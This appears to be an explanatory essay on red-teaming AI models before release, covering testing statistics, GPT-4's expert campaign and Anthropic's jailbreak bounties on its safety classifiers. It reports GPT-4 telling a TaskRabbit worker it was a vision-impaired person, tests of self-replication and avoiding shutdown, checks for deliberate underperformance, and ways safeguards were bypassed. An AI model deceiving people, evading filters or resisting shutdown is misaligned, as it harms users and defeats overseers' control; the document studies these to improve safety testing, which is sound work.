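# How long and how deeply AI models are adversarially tested before release

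## What testing before release involves and what a clean result shows

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means attacking an AI model before its public release to learn what harm it can do or a user can make it do. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some of this testing before every major release. The testers include employees and external evaluators, who may be individuals, private organizations or government bodies.

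*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American Cold War simulations kept the colours, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams that probed the security of classified computer systems. AI developers took the term from computer security. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used outside red teamers since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The paper also quotes a 2023 US executive order that defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

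"Red teaming" is a broad term that people use loosely. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, reports from a workshop of academics, officials and company staff that the field has no agreed best practice, and that many people use the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. This is different from attacking a model's safeguards, which are anything the developer adds to keep the model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. Readers of a test result need to know whether the testers were measuring the model's abilities or its safeguards, because a model can have dangerous knowledge behind good safeguards, or hardly any safeguards but no dangerous knowledge.

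### How it differs from a benchmark

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of questions and scores the answers by a fixed rule. This is close to what NIST, the US standards agency, calls "testing". Its *Outline* (2025) for a future standard reserves that word for a specified, repeatable procedure that measures a defined characteristic, and treats testing as one of many evaluation methods. A red teamer instead chooses each new attempt based on the model's last answer.

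More importantly, red teaming and benchmarks differ in what they can find. Drawing on Microsoft's experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, so a model with a new ability may bring a harm that no existing benchmark covers. They advise starting from the damage a product could do in the world and working backwards to the ways an adversary might cause it. Open-ended harms are hard to test for because nobody has listed or defined them beforehand, so no test is aimed at them.

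Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, its first product built on OpenAI's GPT-4, gives some idea of what open-ended exploration adds. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes two rounds. In the first, more than 20 specialists from law, policy, engineering, security and other fields probed the raw model without a list of risks to work through. In the second, more than 50 attacked the product in weekly sprints, with safeguards in place and the first round's list of risks to work from, and still found new ones. The account gives no count of what the testers found, and it is Microsoft's description of its own work, published by an association of AI developers to which it belongs. But it does acknowledge, against Microsoft's interest, that the first group's list was incomplete.

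Benchmarks have the large advantage that their results can be compared. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber-attack jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards.) Two red-team exercises with different people and different instructions can't be compared in this way. CSET would like to see claims that one system "was red-teamed well" compared with another, but thinks the means of making such claims don't exist yet.

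### From checkpoint to release

When developers release a model, they publish a system card that reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, describes a fairly typical sequence of pre-release steps.

Testing begins during training. The developer saves versions of the model at various points, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and staff run dangerous-capability tests on several of them to see how the model's abilities are developing. They also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model knew the answer. In a test of running political influence campaigns, for instance, Anthropic found both that the helpful-only version was well short of being able to run one unaided and that the finished model refused the tasks.

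Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. External evaluators ran some too, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model's hacking ability and behaviour. External evaluators often test a checkpoint that differs from the released version, and someone then has to argue that their findings also apply to the released model. Anthropic says its published results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless otherwise noted in the card.

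To fix the weaknesses that testing finds, the developer trains the model to refuse more reliably, adds filters, restricts certain uses to approved customers, and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports in its safety overview that staff first re-ran the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds (regression testing), then launched new rounds of automated attacks. Both are necessary, because re-running old attacks shows only whether the fixes stop known jailbreaks, not whether there are ways around them. Majumdar and colleagues add that a team has to track each finding, fix it, and check that the fix has broken nothing else. Without that process, they consider red teaming merely performative.

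Finally, the developer writes up the results and decides on release. Anthropic judges whether a model crosses its danger thresholds from the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints, and publishes the system card alongside the model. A developer may also stage the release, starting with few users or fewer functions and widening access as evidence comes in.

Developers judge how much of this testing a given model needs. According to Anthropic's card, the company may omit high-effort work on models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Such work includes uplift trials, which are experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it makes the depth of testing depend partly on what the developer already believes about the model.

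### Four things to set

Whoever plans a campaign has to settle its duration, depth, expertise and documentation, and a generous allowance of one does not buy the others.

Duration is the testing window, the calendar time between a tester's first access and the date findings are due. Depth covers the access testers get and the tester-hours they spend, meaning the number of people multiplied by the hours each spends attacking the model. A long window can include few tester-hours. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts over six months, which is about six hours a week if spread evenly. Twenty people would put in 160 hours in a single eight-hour day. The experts did have good access, since they used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement that ordinary users face.

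The comparison with twenty people in a day holds only if the twenty know as much. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that red teaming needs varied backgrounds and specialist knowledge to cover the range of possible harm. CSET warns that a team's composition creates blind spots, because a developer picks testers according to the harms it already expects. Majumdar and colleagues note that most processes test only in English, and that most employees who do this work have little training in law, ethics or the social sciences.

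Nobody can weigh a test result without documentation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public disclosures by leading developers and found only one result reported with both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of attempts. Even good figures can mislead. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an older model, reported four bad cases in 328 prompts. Staff had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. Readers can therefore work out how many prompts were risky, but not how often a user would have received a harmful answer.

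### The arithmetic of a clean run

When testing finds no failures, a standard way to quantify the result is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at a stated confidence. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the method as well established and usually used in mechanical and electrical engineering. Kaur credits the simple version, the "rule of three", to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

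Let p be the share of trials on which the model fails. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now ask how large p could be before a clean run would count as a surprise, and let "surprise" mean something that happens one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

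p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 300 test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact upper bound after n clean runs as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) for confidence c, which puts the requirement at 299 runs. Getting below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that getting below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. The same limit applies to aircraft certification.

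Even small rates like these can mean many cases when a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. The last column below is based on a hypothetical billion conversations a day.

| Clean trials | Failure rate bounded below (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate |
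|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100 million |
| 299 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| about 3 million | one in a million | 1,000 |
| about 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

The figures are upper limits. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and a clean run doesn't show which. A clean run can also be a false negative, meaning that the test found no danger where there is one, and this is the usual result when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 10,000 trials would get through AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 95% of the time.

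Machines can run 3 million trials, but a person judging the answers at one minute each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of working time. In practice, another model grades the answers, which creates other problems.

### Why the bound misleads here

Everything above depends on the trials being independent, drawn from the same mix of inputs as real use, and scored correctly. Red teaming breaks all three conditions, some of them by design.

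Test prompts are often not independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the others. Kaur applies the usual correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within it, the test carries about 29% of the information its size suggests. Three hundred clean prompts are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. (Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first-order approximation.) The effective sample shrinks even more with human experts, because a hundred attempts by one expert, each shaped by the one before, count as one trial. If twenty experts work separately and all fail, the sample size is 20, which shows only that such an expert would succeed less than about 14% of the time.

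A single trial by experts can provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten. If the campaign doesn't break the model, that result is as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts would be for a failure rate of one in a thousand. To apply this argument to a real model, a developer would have to try its red team on a model known to be dangerous and publish how often the team succeeded. Kaur notes that developers routinely have such models, but almost none publish the rate.

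The deeper problem is that a clean result on one population of inputs puts no upper limit on failures in another, unless someone can show how the two are related. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This is limited evidence, because ordinary queries are poor stand-ins for attacks and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison. But even a test that matched real use perfectly would not show how often an attacker could succeed, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. If one request in ten million gets past the safeguards, a random test of 3 million requests would miss it about three times in four. An attacker who searches for such a request and finds it can reuse it with a success rate near 100% and share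 it with others. The worst discovery of this kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, and attackers make more progress the more hours they spend.

Jones and colleagues have made the best attempt to fix this. They estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful answer, either by asking the model the same question many times or by computing the probability directly. If the model refuses a query 99 times in 100, a tester who tries it once will probably record a pass, but this method records a 1% risk. Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, so the method takes the ten highest probabilities in a small test, fits a line to how they rise, and extends the line to a much larger number of queries. Using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and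 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which understates the risk. The method is real progress on the problem of scale but not on the problem of attackers, because it assumes that queries in use will be of the same kind as those in the test, and its simulated adversaries do not adapt.

A test counts only the failures its grader recognises. If an automatic grader catches half of the harmful answers, 300 clean runs put an upper bound of 2% on the true failure rate instead of 1%. If it catches a tenth, the bound is about 10%, and if it never recognises a certain kind of harm, no number of clean runs can bound the rate of that harm. In November 2026, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advised developers to check AI graders against human experts and wrote that "a safety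 claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds, from the same Anthropic paper, that single-prompt tests can miss harm that emerges only as a conversation develops. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves.

### What red teaming can prove

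According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none. Anyone can repeat a successful attack to confirm the weakness, while a failed attack shows only that those testers did not get in with the access and time they had. CSET therefore describes results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and objects to treating them as an assurance. Most exercises also test a model in isolation, although much of the harm people worry about depends on the software, tools and institutions around it.

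CSET holds that red teaming of language models, as currently practised, yields no quantifiable results about risk, but Kaur's calculations show that a clean run can be strong evidence when the failure being tested for would be common. If a bad model would fail 1% of the time, 520 clean prompts are stronger evidence for a model than a single failure would be against it. This seems right and is a good reason to keep running benchmarks for everyday harms. The reasoning helps much less with the harms that lead developers to hire biosecurity experts, where failures may be very rare, the input comes from someone looking for the worst case, and one successful attack may be too many.

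So a developer cannot simply test until the model has been shown to be safe. It has to stop for some other reason. That might be a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that says when testing may end, or it might be a launch date. Counting clean runs will not reveal which it was. For that one has to look at what the testers and the people in charge actually did, and six questions get at most of it, whether the thing under test is a language model, a vaccine, an airliner or a bank:

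1. How long did the testing last?
2. How deep did it go, in access and in hours of work?
3. Who did it, and what did they know?
4. What did they write down, and who could read it?
5. What decided that it could stop?
6. What did it miss?

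## GPT-4 and six months of testing by outside experts

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. The model had finished training in August 2022, the same month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is the fullest account of their work. It describes what the experts tested, what they found and how OpenAI's choice of experts may have skewed the results.

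OpenAI's six-month figure, which people usually give as the length of this campaign, covers all the "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" the company did before launch. OpenAI adds that some work on earlier checkpoints began sooner. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, OpenAI likewise says it spent six months aligning the model, using lessons from the adversarial testing and from ChatGPT, released in November 2022. An expert's time with GPT-4 could have ranged from about two months for someone who joined in January to more than six for someone who joined in August. In describing its method, OpenAI doesn't say when the experts joined or how many hours they worked.

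### The people and the versions they saw

OpenAI says more than 50 experts tested GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum, in a summary of the same campaign, says 41, and neither explains the difference. The experts came mainly from thirteen fields: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety work in industry, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. By OpenAI's count, that averages about four people per field, so only one or two specialists may have looked for some dangers.

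The experts had access to early versions of GPT-4 and to later versions whose safeguards were still in development. One early version, "GPT-4-early", followed instructions but had minimal safeguards. OpenAI left the raw model out of the card's comparisons because the experts had found it hard to use effectively. OpenAI's own staff tested several similar versions before running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

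One outside organization, a research non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had the narrower job of testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down, all without human help. ARC concluded that the model could not do this effectively. But ARC had only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). The released model was better at some things that had limited the earlier versions, such as handling long texts. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

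### What the experts found

The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines to assess whether the model could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI judged that this would matter most to people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, especially the longer ones, and the testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 could change what information people had, but was not enough on its own to produce a weapon.

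Another tester connected the model to chemistry databases and search tools, and it found commercially available substitutes for a leukaemia drug. Testing the chatbot alone would not have revealed this ability. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same approach could work for dangerous compounds.

The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. It also wrote convincing fraudulent emails when given background on the target. The testers thought it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor.

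In the best-known episode, ARC's testers had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. This is evidence that the model could deceive someone in pursuit of a task, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so. OpenAI warns that it cherry-picked the examples in the card to illustrate particular risks.

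### What OpenAI changed, and why it stopped

OpenAI used the experts' findings in training. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that one expert got an early version to explain how to synthesize a dangerous chemical. OpenAI then collected more training data on such requests, and the release version refused the same prompt. OpenAI also added red-team prompts to its refusal training data and built new classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to monitor for misuse after release.

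By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less inclined than the older GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of text snippets it produced toxic language 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are large improvements, but they reflect all of the safety training together and compare two different models, so they can't show how much the outside experts contributed. OpenAI also admitted that jailbreaks still worked, and wrote in the card that "many risks still remain". (In the Frontier Model Forum's version of that sentence, "many" has become "some".)

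The campaign could not have caught at least one later problem. In a revised copy of the card, OpenAI credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with first reporting publicly that GPT-4 would sometimes pass requests to the image generator DALL-E 3 that it refused when a user put them in plain English. OpenAI connected the two systems only after GPT-4's release, and the card had explicitly excluded image capabilities.

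OpenAI's account of its preparations gives no rule for deciding when testing was complete. The company describes the release as a balance between reducing risk, letting people benefit and learning from use. One reason it gives for the six months has little to do with finding faults. It worried that a quick launch would push competitors to race and lower their safety standards. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to study this, and they predicted that waiting another six months would ease the pressure, but OpenAI launched without the extra delay. The length of the testing is therefore not evidence that testers had run out of problems to find.

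### Choosing people who can recognise a dangerous answer

A sensible way to recruit testers is to start with a threat, work out what knowledge is needed to recognise a dangerous answer, and then look for people who have it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* recommends pairing each area of testing with the starting question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

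A layperson testing whether a model could help an untrained person build a radiological weapon might record any confident, technical answer as dangerous. But GPT-4 repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity, and its wrong answers often looked persuasive, so a physicist would dismiss some of what alarmed the layperson. Overlooking a dangerous answer is a worse mistake. An answer may look dull and still supply the one step where people usually fail, and only someone who knows where they fail will notice. Anthropic's biosecurity work in 2023, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, took this into account. The company and its experts first defined the threats, then the barriers that keep people from carrying them out, then tasks that would show whether a model could help someone overcome a barrier.

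The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of a threat before anyone can test for it. OpenAI employees usually make the first choice of areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and the outside experts then refine or widen it. For GPT-4, OpenAI chose areas based partly on known problems with earlier models and partly on the uses that people seemed interested in.

OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers introduced bias. It had picked people for their research or professional experience, so the group leaned towards those with higher degrees or industry careers. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. People with similar backgrounds will tend to miss the same problems. OpenAI thought its recruiting had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about, and that the testers' backgrounds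 had affected how they probed the model's politics and values. Its staff also designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view.

### From a tester's notes to a repeatable test

After choosing the testers, OpenAI decides which version of the model they will test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* compares the options. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it may be awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by launch. A version with partial safeguards lets testers try to get past the model's refusals while OpenAI still has time to improve them. Only the released product has every protection, including monitoring and the power to ban users, but by then the public has it too. Testing one version can't answer every question, which is a good reason to test several, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

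OpenAI then chooses the testers' instructions and interface. It often leaves testers free to explore when it wants to discover unknown risks, but may give them a defined threat and a set format for results when it wants to check a known one. Testers who can write programs against the model can try far more inputs than those using the ordinary product, who see what a customer would see. OpenAI has also built tools that display several answers side by side.

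Testers then record each finding, usually with the full prompt and response, the type of harm, a severity rating and an explanation of the rating. OpenAI's staff compare these records with company policy. Sometimes no policy covers the behaviour, and staff must decide whether to write one before they can call the response a failure.

Finally, staff turn the useful findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, they took red-team prompts from areas where the team had found gaps, used GPT-4 to generate many similar ones, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. A few weeks of expert work can produce a test that staff can run on every later model. However, the test covers only variations on what the experts found, and its results are only as reliable as the classifier.

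OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of red teaming is expensive, can distress the people who do it, and becomes harder as models improve, because testers need to know more to judge the answers. It also says that red teaming needs danger thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers accountable for what testers find, but the GPT-4 campaign had neither.

### How the staffing changed by GPT-5

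By the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI relied much more on specialist organizations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside teams used their own methods to test GPT-5 for long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The biology and cybersecurity teams had versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

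OpenAI still used individual experts but asked them a more precise question. A panel of specialists tested a helpful-only version on biological scenarios they devised, then scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This is closer to the real threat than asking whether an answer looks dangerous, but the experts still have to guess how a novice would fare, which an uplift trial would measure directly.

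The outside groups sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about their assessments. OpenAI offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. Its description of the GPT-5 work doesn't include the number of testers or the hours they worked, so it shows broader expertise and better access than in 2022, but not whether people spent more time attacking the model.

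### "Just days"

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, cites eight people familiar with the matter and says staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models. GPT-4's testers had up to six months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, and one source said the tests had turned up dangerous capabilities two months in. Someone involved in testing o3, which OpenAI had yet to release, called the new pace "reckless".

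The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Six months is OpenAI's figure for all its safety work on GPT-4 and probably the most time any tester had, while "days" refers to the access particular evaluators had. That difference may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the complaints came from people who were doing the work.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reports that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models to see how much biological help they could give in the worst case, but had done this only with older, less capable ones. A former technical employee criticised testing checkpoints instead of the final model.

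Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted by TechBriefly (2025). OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient and the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning, and said it follows best practice and documents what it does.

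A machine may now take an hour to run a test that took an expert a week in 2022. But OpenAI says that many of its automated tests grow out of things that people found first. They save time on known dangers, but it is much less clear that they save time on dangers nobody has noticed. OpenAI could check this by counting how many of the problems that GPT-4's experts found late would have turned up in its automated tests without the experts' prompts.

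Outside evaluators may not be able to make up for a short testing window with automation. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share a single connection to the model with other groups. They soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time they have.

### What one late discovery can show

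It is tempting to conclude from the two-month discovery that testing should last at least two months. All it really shows is that a shorter campaign, run in the same way, could have missed something important. A little arithmetic shows how weak a guide it is to the right length. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a certain fault in every month of work, and that finding it takes μ months on average. The probability that they find it within t months is then

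1 − e^(−t/μ)

A single discovery at two months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any average search time from about 16 days to 79 months (more than six years). If the average were 16 days, a search would last two months or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 79 months, testers would succeed within two months equally rarely. For a 95% chance of finding such a fault, testers need to search for about three times the average, which is between seven weeks and twenty years. The anecdote is even weaker evidence than this range suggests, because testers who stop after six months can't report faults that would have taken seven months to find.

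The assumption of a constant chance of discovery is also doubtful, because OpenAI was recruiting people and changing the model throughout. The right specialist may have joined in the second month, in which case the remedy is to recruit earlier. A more capable version may have arrived, in which case testers need time with the later versions. Or one person may have needed two months of work to find the capability, and only in that case is a longer testing period clearly the remedy. The press accounts do not identify the capability or describe how it was found.

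OpenAI could settle much of the question of whether six months was long enough by publishing the date of each serious finding, the model version it came from and the tester-hours spent up to that point. If testers were still finding serious problems at a steady rate in March 2023, six months was too short. If skilled testers were still looking but had stopped finding them by Christmas 2022, the later months of testing by that group added little, though a different group might have found more.

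## Anthropic's safeguards attacked for thousands of hours

Anthropic has published an estimate of the hours testers spent attacking one of its safeguards, a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, though not a whole model. OpenAI gave no estimate of testing hours for GPT-4. Outsiders spent roughly 8,400 hours trying to get past Anthropic's filters, first in a private campaign and then in a public one in February 2025. Nobody fully succeeded in the private campaign, but someone did in the public one, which took fewer hours.

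*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the filters are themselves language models. One checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway. To train them, Anthropic's researchers wrote, in ordinary language, a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden topics, and had a model without safeguards write examples of each.

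The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they were most worried about someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an attack that works only occasionally is of limited use.

### The private bounty

Anthropic ran the private campaign with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They included professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

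The testers had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automatic grader found it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. For most of the campaign, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest one and more than 30 answered the easiest.

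One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let the system send a little more text after the filter had flagged the answer. They don't count this as a failure of the filters. That is a fair way to judge the method, but it is lenient for a product, because a real attacker would still have received the text.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap, and the testers found several such attacks. Sharma and colleagues give a reason to worry less about partial success. They imagine a process with many steps and an attacker who succeeds as often as their best tester did, on six questions in ten. The attacker's chance of getting detailed help with every step is then about 8% for five steps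 and 0.6% for ten. However, this assumes that success on each step is independent of the others, which isn't true of a universal jailbreak.

### Counting the hours

Anthropic estimates that testers spent 4,720 hours on the private bounty, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the company's announcements is the low end of that range. Staff divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time and counted every block in which a tester used the system. They also asked testers how long they had worked, paid $50 for each reply whatever the answer, and used the replies to correct the count. Sharma and colleagues warn that testers may have overstated their hours.

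Even a careful estimate of tester-hours is uncertain by a factor of two, and it is a poor measure of the testers' skill or motivation. The average active tester put in about 26 hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, about $20 an hour, which is not much for a specialist who could find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. Because testers were paid once they reached half the detail, they also had little reason to improve an attack beyond that point.

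### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader showed participants whether they had passed. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

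Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic paid all four. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, one of them used a universal jailbreak and another used a borderline-universal one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* adds that the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

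| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated tester-hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | ten, on four types of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Standard for an answer | half the detail of an unprotected model | enough overlap with an unprotected model's answer, as judged by Claude |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
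| First to answer everything | nobody | day six |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, plus one borderline |

The participant figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, the same number it gives for all participants, so it may leave out people who tried that level and failed. The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculates that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different result if graded again.

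### Why the second campaign succeeded

Anthropic changed several things between the campaigns, and any of them could explain the difference. Most obviously, private testers got one retry, while public participants could use the grader repeatedly to see whether they were getting closer. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such feedback and would have to try following the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

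The filters may also have changed between the private bounty and the public test. The prototype in the private bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it doesn't say which version the public attacked. If it was the newer one, the public faced filters that let far more traffic through.

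Luck may also explain much of the difference. By the zero-failure bound, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak is still compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours, which would produce two or three in 3,700 more hours. If the two systems were equally hard to break, there would be a 44% chance that the one clear universal jailbreak came in the public campaign. The four people who passed every level are harder to explain by luck. If they worked independently and the standards were the same, the chance that all four would be in the public campaign would be about 4%. But the standards differed, so this is moderate evidence at best that the public system was easier to beat.

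The public participants averaged only about 11 hours each, so long individual effort didn't make the difference. A developer could probably get more from the same number of hours by giving testers quick feedback and recruiting more widely. Anthropic would have announced a second clean result if it had planned a five-day challenge.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) report more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the filters' successor. No attack got all eight target answers in as much detail as an undefended model gives. By the same arithmetic, that result is compatible with a universal jailbreak about every 570 hours. The successor may well be better, and UK and US government testers also attacked versions of it, but the hours alone are weaker evidence than the private bounty provided for the original filters.

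### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer can't predict what more attempts would find just from the number of hours testers spent, so it needs a way to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then extend the trend among the queries most likely to do so. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume they follow the one called the Gumbel distribution.

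Let Q(n) be the chance that the worst query in n produces the harmful answer. Their assumption then gives

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in the test. To see what this means, write Q as 10^(−d), so that d is 6 for one in a million and 4 for one in 10,000. Every time the number of queries grows tenfold, d shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose the worst query in 100 gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. Then d has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase in queries lowers it by a third again, to 2.67, or about one time in 460, and the next lowers it to 1.78. The developer has seen no query that gives a harmful answer more often than one time in 10,000, but should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to do so about one time in 60.

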